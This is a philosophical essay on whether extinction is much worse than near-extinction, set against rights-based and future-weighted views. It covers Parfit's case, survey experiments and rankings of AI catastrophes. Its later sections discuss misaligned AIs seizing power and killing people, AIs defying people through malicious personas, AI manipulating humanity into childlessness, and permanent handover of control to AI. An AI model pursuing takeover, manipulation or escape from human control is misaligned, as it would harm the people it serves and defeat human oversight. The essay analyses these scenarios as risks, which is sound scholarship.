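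Whether X is present depends on which wrong it is. The last people alive have agreed to be the last, so they have no complaint against one another. Humanity as a group may have consented too, if the group consists of everyone now alive. Past generations haven't consented, and Kaczmarek and Beard designed their argument for such a unanimous decision. A duty owed to nobody also applies in full, since nobody can release us from it. Any theorist who relies on the wrong to past generations or the duty owed to nobody, and makes it large enough for Parfit's ranking, must therefore accept that choosing the long life is worse than killing 98 percent of humanity.

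McKinnon meets a related difficulty when she asks whether people have a basic right to security that every individual must respect. She imagines that most people stop having children, and that humanity dwindles within a century to a few groups who still do. If each person has a duty to protect everyone's security, those who stopped having children have violated everyone's right to it, including their own. McKinnon thinks the right to security would then conflict with the freedom not to have children. She prefers to treat security as a public good that people need in order to enjoy their rights.

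On Finneron-Burns's contractualism, nobody has an objection to the thousand-year lives, provided that the people who choose them aren't distressed by being the last. This avoids calling people murderers for not having children, but it also leaves X at zero in this case and limits the second difference to whatever distress a war would cause.

### Why would the wrong jump with the last victims?

A theorist can reply that someone commits the further wrong only by ending humanity through killing. On this view, an attacker who starts an extinction war is guilty of all of it, and the people in Parfit's case are innocent of it because they kill nobody. This fits many people's reactions to the two cases, but the theorist must still explain why the killing becomes so much worse when it reaches the last people.

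Suppose humanity could recover from 80,000 survivors but not from fewer. An attacker who kills all but 80,000 people has killed almost 8.3 billion without committing any of the further wrong, X. If killing the last 80,000 then adds a further wrong equal to 8.1 billion killings, each of their deaths carries an extra wrong equal to about 100,000 killings. But these people have the same right not to be killed as everyone killed before them.

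The attacker's intention can't explain the jump. Somebody who means to kill everyone but kills only 99 percent has the same intention as somebody who succeeds, so a wrong that lies in the intention is present in both cases. The Genocide Convention, which the United Nations approved in 1948, applies to acts intended to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". Humanity is not a group of that kind, but the convention shows that a crime against a group need not involve the group's complete destruction.

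Two proposals for new international crimes differ on this point. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues for a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity. McKinnon proposes "postericide", intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about near extinction. Humanity is near extinction, in her sense, when a process is under way that would wipe it out if it continued, however many people are left. Her law would respond to the damage this state does to people's security, and she says that it "does not aim to prevent human extinction per se". The wrong therefore begins before the last death, and her proposal gives no reason to think that wrongness jumps at that death. Omnicide fits the idea of a jump better, but making it a separate crime doesn't show that it is 8.1 billion killings worse.

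A small change to Parfit's case helps show what could explain the jump. Suppose everyone chooses the long life except a million people, who want children, and the others kill them. Many of us would think this far worse than a million ordinary murders. Now suppose the million had become infertile before the attack. In both cases, the killers violate the same right a million times and humanity ends. Yet the enormous further wrong seems to be present only when the victims could have had descendants, because only then do the killings take away humanity's future.

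The theorist might answer that taking a future by force is worse than giving one up. A burglar who takes a painting wrongs its owner, who could have given it away without wronging anyone, and the theft is more serious if the painting is valuable. On this view, the size of X depends on the value of the future, but losing that future is a wrong only because killing causes the loss. The comparison requires someone to whom the future belongs, and the obvious candidates are the million people who wanted children. Losing the chance of descendants is a serious additional wrong to them, but for X to reach 8.1 billion, the wrong to each would have to equal more than 8,000 killings. If the rest of X comes from the value of what their descendants would have enjoyed and achieved, the loss of the future matters independently of anyone's claim, and it is hard to see why it should stop mattering when people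 give the future up freely.

### Rights as one part of morality

A defender of rights can accept this by holding that morality includes more than rights. Killing someone violates that person's right, and losing humanity's future is bad for another reason.

Parfit discussed a principle that would rule this answer out, which he called the No Complainants Claim: an act is wrong only if there is or will be someone whom it has wronged. He granted that the claim has considerable psychological and moral force. Scanlon's contractualism can lead to it if we add that nobody can reasonably object to a principle that isn't worse for them, and Parfit agreed that "we can't owe anything to people who never exist". But he noted that Scanlon doesn't intend his account of what we owe to one another to cover all of morality.

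Parfit added a reason for looking beyond complaints. If we don't create people, nobody exists who could regret it, but people we do create have reasons to be grateful if their lives are good. We can avoid giving anyone cause for complaint by doing nothing, but we can give people cause for gratitude only by doing something good for them. He allowed that avoiding complaints may be morally more important, but thought this could only be a difference of degree. He meant to return to the No Complainants Claim later in the essay but never did.

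This answer passes the test that was hard for the four candidates, because the size of the extra loss no longer has to come from anybody's right. The loss can be as large as the value of the future, so the second difference can exceed the first if recovery is likely enough. People who choose the thousand-year lives bring about an immense loss but violate nobody's rights, so we needn't compare them to people who kill 98 percent of humanity. There is also no unexplained jump, because the future is lost once too few people remain to continue it.

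However, this answer passes the test because of the value it gives the future, not because of its theory of rights. If we remove that value, the ratio returns to 99 to 1. If we keep it but remove the rights, Parfit's ranking remains, and the second difference becomes larger relative to the first if the killings count for less.

The theorist also needs an account of what makes the future valuable, and rights give little guidance on that. One could measure its value by adding up happy lives, but Owen Clifton, in a paper announced by Queen's University, objects that a dystopia may contain more happiness on balance than a utopia. The sum therefore doesn't explain why losing a utopia would matter terribly and losing a dystopia would not. Frick instead bases the reason to preserve humanity on humanity's own value and, in a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, wants it to survive "in a flourishing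 state" rather than grimly soldier on. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against all views that value humanity's existence in addition to future people's welfare.

Rights still limit what people may do to prevent the loss. Suppose everyone is about to take the thousand-year treatment, and a government could secure humanity's long future by forcing 100,000 people to stay fertile and have children. A defender of rights can agree with Parfit about how much the world would lose and still say that the government must not force them.

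## Which difference do people judge greater, and what does that show?

Parfit guessed in 1984 that most people would find the first difference greater. Schubert, Caviola and Faber were the first to test this, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They put a version of his comparison to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and then to two smaller groups. Most people answered as Parfit had guessed, but when participants read that survival would lead to a very good future, most chose the second difference.

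### The 2019 experiments

Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100 percent. Only those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst answered the main question, which was whether the difference "in terms of badness" is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

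The researchers changed Parfit's wording in three ways. They wrote "no catastrophe" instead of "peace" because the pleasant associations of "peace" might affect the answers. They wrote "a catastrophe" because they saw no reason to specify a nuclear war. They lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more believable.

With the lower toll, the first step causes four times as many deaths as the second, rather than 99 times as many. At today's population, 1.66 billion people would survive. If they were certain to recover, the second difference would be greater as long as more than 5 billion people were still to come, compared with 8.1 billion in Parfit's own case. Parfit's view is therefore easier to defend in the new version than in the original, but only 23 percent of the British participants agreed with him.

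Schubert and his colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, four of which they designed to find out why people answer as they do. One replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilize people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from the deaths of many people and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the last version, humanity lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression, even after the 80 percent catastrophe, once the population has returned to its original size, while extinction means the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture.

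The table gives the percentage who judged the second difference greater, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
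| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

All four changes made a statistically significant difference in Britain. In the United States three of them did, but the effect of sterilization was not quite significant (p = 0.059, where the usual limit is 0.05).

The last column comes from a very small group, which Schubert and colleagues recruited through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and through social media groups about existential risk. They kept only respondents who named reducing that risk as their most important cause. The 86 percent who chose the second difference without a prompt are 24 of 28 people.

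The rule about the expected order excluded 17 percent of the British participants who saw no prompt, and 34 of the 99 Oxford students. In a talk about the research, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into the unexpected rankings, because online samples always produce some answers that are hard to understand. That may explain some of the rankings, but it is less convincing for a third of the Oxford students. Some participants may really not think extinction is the worst outcome. In a preliminary survey by the same team, 40 of 183 Americans did not call human extinction bad.

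Participants also saw any extra text before they ranked the outcomes, so the rule could have removed different kinds of people from different versions. But the differences between versions remain if we count everyone who saw each one, including people the researchers never asked the main question. The British share choosing the second difference is then 19 percent with no prompt, 39 percent with the reminder and 67 percent with the very good future.

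### Newer surveys

Later surveys have mostly asked about other things. Schubert and Caviola (2024) still relied on the figures from 2019 when they returned to Parfit's comparison in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each of three samples, 66 to 70 percent said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, while 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. The rest said neither. Americans who ranked eight social issues put reducing the risk of extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

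Nobody in these surveys made Parfit's comparison between extinction and near-extinction, but Americans did rate possible reasons why extinction would be bad. They most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. The first two reasons concern humanity's achievements or its future, so people seem to care about such losses when they see them listed, even if few mention them when comparing death tolls.

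Surveys about AI have asked how likely extinction is, not how bad it would be. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9 percent of the Americans surveyed agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 percent. It also reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard, asked almost the same question before the event, gave a median answer between 40 and 60 percent. Because the question combines extinction with an outcome that people could survive, the answers don't show how much worse anyone thinks extinction is.

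Opinions may also have changed since researchers collected these answers. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), by September 2026 people outside the AI companies increasingly took warnings of extinction as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. Schubert and his colleagues recruited most of their participants online, and only 35 percent of the main British sample were women. Better data may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, which runs until 2028 and includes nationally representative surveys and experiments on human extinction.

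### Did people overlook the future?

Schubert and his colleagues think that people asked the question without a reminder focus on the victims and neglect what would happen afterwards, so they doubt that these answers are people's well-considered views. The reminder's effect supports this doubt. It contained little that participants couldn't have worked out for themselves, yet it raised the share choosing the second difference by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States.

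But oversight can't be the whole explanation, because many participants still chose the first difference after reading that extinction would end humanity's future and that a smaller catastrophe might not. Among the Americans, 61 percent did, and the British participants split almost evenly, 97 to 96.

Some of them may have cared about future people but doubted that humanity would recover from losing 80 percent of its members. They may also have expected the future to be worth little. The Americans in the preliminary survey expected it to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to judge extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). In his talk, Schubert mentioned another early survey in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. The version that stipulates a very good future removes both doubts, which could explain much of the further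 rise from 50 to 77 percent.

Others may have given little weight to lives that never begin. Schubert and Caviola doubt that this view is common. They cite research in which participants thought, on average, that adding happy people makes the world morally better. But participants can disagree a lot around an average. In the preliminary survey of 2019, the average answer to a similar question was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint of 4, so a large minority could have thought that new happy people don't make the world better.

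The sterilization version helps show how people might weigh the two kinds of loss. Suppose killing 1 percent of humanity counts as a loss of 1, losing the whole future counts as a loss of L, and humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe. The first difference is then 80 and the second is 20 + L, so the second is greater only if L exceeds 60. If sterilizing someone is a tenth as bad as killing them, the first difference falls to 8 and the second to 2 + L, so L only has to exceed 6. Anyone who puts L between 6 and 60 will therefore choose the first difference when the catastrophe kills people and the second when it sterilizes them. In Britain, the share choosing the second difference rose from 23 to 47 percent, as we would expect if about a quarter of people thought this way. The effect was smaller in America, so it is risky to rely on that figure.

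### Or did the prompts lead them?

A defender of rights can object that the longer versions were not neutral. In the reminder, the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences when ranking the outcomes, though they didn't say that the lost future is bad. Parfit and the rights theorist disagree partly about whether those consequences should affect the ranking when nobody has a claim to them. Participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

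The researchers also didn't test a prompt favoring the opposite answer, such as one asking participants to remember that each person killed had a life of their own to lose, and that people who are never born can't miss anything. When an audience member at his talk asked about a version that emphasized suffering, Schubert replied that the team hadn't considered one. He also called the version with the very good future "very strong" and said that a weaker one might persuade fewer people. If a prompt about the victims lowered the share choosing the second difference from 23 percent to, say, 10, we would have less reason to think that the researchers' reminder had corrected a mistake.

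This objection is stronger against the reminder than against the very good future. Parfit's argument depended on humanity recovering and having something worth recovering for, so it is fair to ask what people think when they can take both for granted. People can be told these facts without caring about them. Someone who counts only deaths could still judge the first step greater because it involves four times as many, as 23 percent of the British participants and 33 percent of the Americans may have done. Most of the others must already have given the future some weight, unless they were just following a strong hint.

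The wording without a prompt isn't neutral either, because it describes people being killed immediately but not what happens to the survivors. People who read it are therefore likely to answer about the deaths. Schubert, in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concluded that people's views on the badness of extinction may be unusually unstable, partly because the question is hard and partly because few people have thought about it. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, we can estimate that about half of the British participants would have given a different answer if they had read about the very good future instead of the catastrophe alone.

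### What the majority's answer is worth to a rights theorist

Most people, when unprompted, judge the first difference greater, as does a rights theorist who holds the counting view. How much their answer supports the counting view depends on why they gave it.

If the participants overlooked the future, their agreement gives the theorist very little support. She has thought about the future and concluded that its loss wrongs nobody, whereas they would have reached the same ranking without considering it. She would do better to cite those who still chose the first difference after the reminder, because they had the relevant facts.

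If the prompts steered people's answers, the 50 and 77 percent figures are weaker evidence against her. She still can't treat the unprompted answers as support for a rights-based view, because the researchers never said what caused the catastrophe. On the counting view, the ratio between the two differences is four to one if the cause was a war, but both differences are zero if it was an asteroid that nobody could have stopped. Participants who compared the two differences without knowing the cause were probably thinking about deaths or suffering rather than rights violations.

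She also has trouble explaining why the answers changed. If somebody deliberately caused each catastrophe, the count of violations is four to one in all four versions. That includes the version with the very good future, because nobody commits crimes in that future and so no later murders complicate the count. Yet the share of British participants choosing the second difference was 23 percent when the victims were killed, 47 percent when they were sterilized, 50 percent with the reminder and 77 percent with the very good future. Most people's judgements therefore can't come from counting violations alone. They fit better with the view that killing is terrible and that losing the future is also bad, for a reason that needn't involve anyone's rights.

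The answers about zebras suggest the same thing. Of the British participants, 44 percent judged the step from losing 80 percent of zebras to losing all of them to be the greater one, though presumably few did so because of what future zebras might achieve. They may have valued the species itself, much as Frick values humanity. Or they may have answered this way because people are used to hearing about animals as species to conserve and about humans as individuals to save.

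To test the theorist's view more directly, researchers could tell half the participants that a government started the catastrophe on purpose and the other half that an asteroid caused it. If both groups chose the first difference equally often, that would suggest they were counting deaths whether or not anyone had wronged the victims.

### Majorities and reflective minorities

Even if a stable majority disagreed with Parfit, that wouldn't show he was wrong. He expected most people to disagree, and his argument could be sound however many people dislike its conclusion. At most, a widespread judgement is a reason to look for a mistake in the argument, and it is a weak reason when a short reminder changes so many people's answers.

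In both national samples, participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to choose the second difference. Schubert and his colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to Parfit's view. But the link was modest, especially in the United States (the odds ratios were 1.6 in Britain and 1.2 in America, where 1 would mean no link). Doing well on the test also doesn't show that someone is good at ethics, since we can't check answers to Parfit's question the way we can check answers on the test.

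The 24 people out of 28 are no better as judges. They may have chosen their cause because they already agreed with Parfit, and many probably already knew his argument. One could just as easily find a group devoted to preventing murder and report that its members care most about murders. Schubert and his colleagues use the group only to show that people's answers to the question are related to what they do with their lives.

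Professional philosophers have at least considered the alternatives, but they don't agree. Roberts, for example, considers McMahan's explanation of why extinction would be bad incomplete. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' answers to two well-known puzzles about saving lives depended substantially on how the cases were worded and ordered.

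A poll of philosophers would also need a question that they all understood in the same way. *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, invited them to take a survey of about 50 questions. One question was whether a world without humanity would be good, all things considered. A reader pointed out that this could mean either that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with people.

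Some supporters of Parfit would give intuitions less weight. Beckstead argues in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future* that our moral judgements are less reliable than many would hope, because people have accepted morally absurd practices, irrelevant factors influence our judgements, and common moral convictions contradict one another. This is a reasonable reply to the 77 percent of British participants who disagreed with Parfit when nobody prompted them. But it applies equally to the 77 percent who agreed with him after reading about a utopia, and to anyone who accepts his ranking because extinction just seems much worse. Parfit's supporters would then have to defend the ranking by arguing that future lives or achievements matter and that the survivors would probably recover. Rights theorists would have to explain why the loss of those lives or achievements shouldn't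 count if nobody has a claim to them.

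## How do catastrophes caused by AI rank against extinction caused by AI?

Surveys of AI researchers have combined human extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, and the word "doom" is just as broad. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what the similarly bad outcomes could be. The answer depends on whether one takes the counting view or a future-weighted view.

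The table scores five outcomes on both views. Peace scores 0, and extinction with nothing of value afterwards scores 100.

| Outcome | Counting view | Future-weighted view |
|---|---|---|
| AI weapon: people use AI to kill 99 percent of humanity, and the survivors are free to rebuild | 99 | 10 |
| Hostile AI: an AI kills 99 percent and stays in control | 99.01 | 99.5 |
| Empty extinction: AI kills everyone and nothing of value follows | 100 | 100 |
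| Succession: AI kills everyone, and AI systems whose lives matter morally take our place | 100 | 50 |
| Loss of control: few people die, but humanity permanently loses control of its future | 1 | 50 |

The counting scores assume that somebody violates a right whenever an AI kills, and that losing one's liberty for life is a hundredth as serious as being killed. The future-weighted scores use Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, so 8.3 billion deaths add less than 0.002 to any score. They also assume that free survivors have a 90 percent chance of recovery and that the successors' future is worth half of ours. Finally, they assume that the hostile AI keeps its survivors at 83 million for good and that human lives under permanent AI control are half as good as free ones, so those survivors keep only 0.5 percent of the future's value. The two scores of 50 are illustrations and could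 be almost anything.

On the counting view, the first four outcomes are within one point of each other, and loss of control is 98 points below them. On the future-weighted view, the same four outcomes range from 10 to 100.

### Who is in control after 99 percent have died?

If somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills 99 percent of people, the direct danger is the virus, as Benthall points out, and AI contributes by making it cheaper or more likely. Once the virus has died out, no AI would prevent the survivors from recovering. They would also have intact farmland, factories and libraries, without a nuclear winter, so their prospects may be better than in Parfit's war. If their chance of recovery is 90 percent, the difference between peace and the virus is 10, and the difference between the virus and extinction is 90. The second difference is greater, as Parfit argued.

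If the killer is a hostile AI that stays in control, the first difference is 99.5 and the second is 0.5. The counting view also makes the first difference far greater, but here the reason is the lost future. Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors recover, and an AI that remains in power may never let them. The second difference would be greater only if the survivors were more likely than not to regain their freedom and then rebuild. Rodriguez's reasons for expecting humanity to survive a collapse concern food, cold and isolation, so they give little reason to expect recovery under an AI that can spot every new factory.

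Such an AI might still have a reason to leave some people alive. Ryan Greenblatt discusses this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025), where a takeover means that misaligned AIs, which act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even very slight concern for people might therefore be enough to save them. But he adds that an AI with so little concern might boil the oceans and keep the humans in a shelter. Those people would survive but would not rebuild civilization.

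An AI could also kill 99 percent of humanity in a failed takeover. The survivors would be free, so on a future-weighted view the outcome would be about as bad as the one caused by the AI weapon. If the AI won, it might let the 83 million survivors multiply until there were 8.3 billion people again. Most of the future people would then exist, but under permanent supervision, so the long-run result would resemble loss of control.

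All of this makes little difference on the counting view. The hostile AI is worse than the weapon by 0.01, because 83 million survivors lose their liberty. Even if losing their liberty were as serious as being killed, the gap would be only 1.

### How many people would an AI takeover kill?

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, the expected death toll is about half of the people alive and the chance of extinction is about 25 percent. He attributes 15 percentage points of that chance to industrial expansion, which could kill people as a by-product, and about 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people. The seizure of power itself adds about 5 percent, if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. If humanity survives, he expects around 35 percent of people to die.

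These numbers depend heavily on whether an AI would care about people at all. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. A commenter who found his reasoning sensible put the chance at no more than 15 percent, which would make extinction far more likely.

John Clark Levin, replying in 2026, expects an AI catastrophe to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He thinks people would fight back, so an AI that began killing billions would have to kill the rest to be safe. Armies, hospitals and power grids would limit the deaths, but if they failed, nothing else would. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill half the passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest.

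Levin gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in "zoo-like conditions". He gives 8 percent to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, killing between 1 and 99 percent of people, and 63 percent to it killing fewer than 1 percent. That forecast doesn't assume a takeover. If one happens, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. Others doubt that AI could easily kill every last person, among them a scientist at the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

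All of these figures are guesses, and the disagreement over them matters much more on the counting view than on the view that the main loss is the future. Greenblatt writes that for typical worldviews it shouldn't change anyone's actions much whether a takeover kills 25 or 90 percent of people in expectation. That is reasonable if the main loss is the future, since humanity loses control of it in either case. On the counting view, the difference is 5.4 billion killings.

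If Levin is right, takeovers that leave a sizeable minority alive will be rare. In practice, the most important comparison would then be between extinction and a world in which nearly everyone lives but humans are no longer in charge.

### Are AI successors a form of humanity?

Succession and empty extinction have the same 8.3 billion victims, so a count of human victims ranks them equally. A future-weighted view also considers the value of the successors' future. If that future is worth a share v of the one humanity would have had, succession scores 100 × (1 − v), compared with 100 for empty extinction. The score is 90 when v is 0.1 and 10 when v is 0.9. If the successors' lives are miserable, v is negative and succession is worse than empty extinction.

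Someone who adds up happy lives will want to know whether the successors are conscious and how many there are. Parfit's second group will also ask what the successors discover and create. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) combines these concerns by asking whether AI successors would have consciousness, individuality and art. If nobody can tell whether machines are conscious, an observer could watch an AI kill everyone and build a busy civilization without knowing whether anyone in it was conscious.

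Some definitions of humanity imply that replacement by AI isn't extinction. Sauchelli collects several in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk partly as a threat of extinction to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI. Toby Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Finneron-Burns wants a narrower definition that requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. Torres has pointed out that if an AI counts as our descendant and kills every *Homo sapiens*, the act is closer to genocide than to the murder of all humanity.

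Sauchelli argues that whether an AI could be one of us depends on what we are. If each of us is a living organism, a view called animalism, a computer can't be one of us. If we are minds, and anything organised in the right way can have a mind whatever it is made of, some AIs could be one of us. Sauchelli doubts that any will be, mainly because it is unclear that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

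The same question arises for people who want to become machines. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that public debate focuses on those who would let AI replace us and overlooks those who hope to upload their own minds to computers. People who upload may survive if we are minds, but they die if we are organisms. Even then, those who choose it freely violate nobody's right not to be killed.

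On the counting view, the definition of extinction doesn't matter, because the same number of people die on every definition. But it matters a great deal to a rights theorist who adds a further wrong, X, for ending humanity. To reach Parfit's ranking, X must be about 98 points, so extinction without successors scores about 198. If AI successors count as humanity, X doesn't apply when they replace us, and the score is 100. A killer could then roughly halve the seriousness of the crime by leaving a suitable machine running, although every victim would have just as strong a complaint.

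Counting the successors' own rights doesn't help either. Over a long enough future, they would presumably wrong one another. A count of wrongs over all time would add these to the original killings and rank succession below extinction with no successors, for the same reason that it eventually ranks peace below a war that kills everyone.

### The case for letting AI replace us

A future-weighted view can even rank succession above peace. On the figures used here, everyone alive makes up about one part in 60,000 of the future. If the successors' future were better than ours by more than that fraction, the gain would outweigh the deaths of all 8.3 billion people.

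In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns against this kind of reasoning, arguing that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. He also criticises accelerationists, who regard more intelligent machines as our rightful heirs. One of his examples is the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said that human extinction would be "OK" if we were really holding the universe back. Hendrycks also cites researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 percent because they think it will be fitter to survive.

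Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of the utilitarians he names want humanity to die out. He worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and achieving the greatest possible wellbeing. If voters decided to keep humans in charge, for example, some employees of an AI company might think this would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness, and release AIs capable of taking over. He objects that a small group would be gambling with everyone's future based on values that most people reject. He instead recommends Eigenism, a theory that we should give more weight to the wellbeing of those we are more closely connected to.

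The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should engineer our own extinction and let artificial creatures replace us. Shiller starts from the idea that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves, even if our choice changes who they will be. He sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should make them much better off when this takes only a small sacrifice. Human bodies evolved to survive and reproduce, not to be happy, so we age, fall ill and want things we can't have. If we could design artificial creatures without these faults, the land and energy that support us would do more good supporting them.

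Shiller rules out killing anyone or forcing the change on people who don't want it. Each generation would have fewer children until the last humans lived out their lives alongside their artificial successors. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this, and he suggests that a token number of people could remain for diversity. He lists ways to resist his argument, including denying that artificial minds are possible, finding something irreplaceable in us, and holding that we owe little to future generations.

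On the counting view, Shiller's proposal scores 0, because nobody violates anyone's rights. A defender of rights can condemn the deaths in the table's version of succession but has no complaint against Shiller's peaceful version. Rights don't give anyone a reason to bring about the peaceful version either, since an artificial creature that nobody builds has no claim to exist.

Readers raised further objections to Hendrycks in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One complained that he treats impartial concern as wrong because people dislike its conclusions, when slave owners would have disliked them too. Another argued that a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's wellbeing, including its own. If so, people who rush to build superintelligence hoping for happy successors are more likely to cause extinction that leaves none. Someone replied that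 an AI could take over and still be good at making itself happy.

Someone can prefer succession to empty extinction without wanting either. *Why I am not a successionist* imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay treats this very differently from chimpanzees evolving into humans, and it rejects replacement even by AIs that would be better than us. But if our extinction were almost inevitable, it would recommend trying to build a worthy successor. This amounts to giving v a value between 0 and 1.

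Nozick's constraints fit this position well. A defender of rights can accept that happy successors would make extinction a smaller loss, or even that their world would be better than ours, and still deny that anyone may kill a single person to create that world. On this view, Hendrycks's employees would be wrong to impose a risk of death on people who had voted against it, even if their calculations were correct.

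### Losing the future without a killing

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) reports a conversation with a man building AI at a large company who expects superintelligence to disempower humanity permanently. He considers this "much better" than everyone dying, which is what he fears most. He is right by 99 points on the counting view, but on a future-weighted view he is right only if life under the AI is worth a good deal.

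If humanity lost control to AI, it is hard to say what each person would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is about humanity's ability to set its own goals, which no individual has today. One person among 8.3 billion has almost no influence over the next million years. If an AI let people work, marry and worship as they liked, and made only the decisions that governments make now, it might not violate any of the negative rights Nozick defends. A count of individual violations could therefore miss an enormous loss to humanity, because each person would have lost very little.

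If living under permanent AI control violates a right, it also violates the rights of everyone born later. If each violation is a hundredth as serious as a killing, then at 140 million births a year, it would take about 5,900 years for the violations to be as serious in total as killing everyone alive today. If later generations are counted, loss of control could therefore rank as worse than extinction, even if it never killed anyone.

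Some people want a version of loss of control. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that AIs take over most important decisions once tests have shown that they are aligned, coherent and good at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog expects these AIs to avoid disasters that humans might blunder into, such as the mistreatment of vast numbers of digital minds. If that is right, loss of control could score below 0, which would make it better than peace under human rule.

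Bentham's Bulldog replies to the charge of disenfranchising humans that we already hand decisions to elected representatives. The comparison is weak if the handover is permanent, because voters can remove a government. The essay also suggests that people could give digital minds the vote, and that digital minds could become so numerous that they made nearly all the decisions. This is harder for a rights theorist to answer, because humans would still have their votes and being in the minority doesn't violate anyone's rights.

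Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favours a handover to AI, and describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. As the title indicates, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has denied supporting it.

Torres describes an even gentler extinction, in which a superintelligence convinces everyone that having children is wrong and humanity dies out over about 120 years. If it uses honest arguments and coerces nobody, the case is like Feinberg's compact and scores 0 on the counting view. People who think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved would not object either. On a future-weighted view, the extinction scores 100 unless something valuable comes after us. If the AI manipulates people instead, it wrongs them, perhaps seriously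 if they had wanted a family. But even if manipulating each person counts as a tenth of a killing, the score on the counting view is only 10.

### Who violates rights when an AI kills?

Whoever releases an AI-designed virus kills people as surely as a general who launches missiles. When an AI kills on its own initiative, it is less clear that anyone has violated a right, because an AI may have no duties.

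An AI would probably owe people a duty only if it could understand that they have claims on it and act on that understanding. A superintelligence could surely explain the right not to be killed, but that doesn't show that it could care about the right. Levin observes that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or consciously malicious persona. We excuse people who kill during a psychotic episode and blame those who kill out of malice. A defender of rights may have to draw the same distinction among AIs, if AIs can be responsible at all.

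The people who built the AI can bear duties. Negligence law already holds polluters liable for injuries they never intended, and a company that releases an AI it can't control could wrong everyone the AI kills. But most of us think negligence is less serious than murder, which has a strange effect on the ranking. In every row of the next table, the people who use the AI weapon murder their victims.

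| Who wrongs the victims of empty extinction? | AI weapon | Empty extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, or builders as guilty as murderers | 99 | 100 |
| Only the builders, whose negligence counts as a tenth of a killing | 99 | 10 |
| Nobody, because the AI has no duties and its builders took proper care | 99 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the deliberate killing of 99 percent of people is ranked as far worse than the accidental death of everyone. That may be defensible as a comparison of crimes, but as a ranking of outcomes it is as odd as the asteroid ranking.

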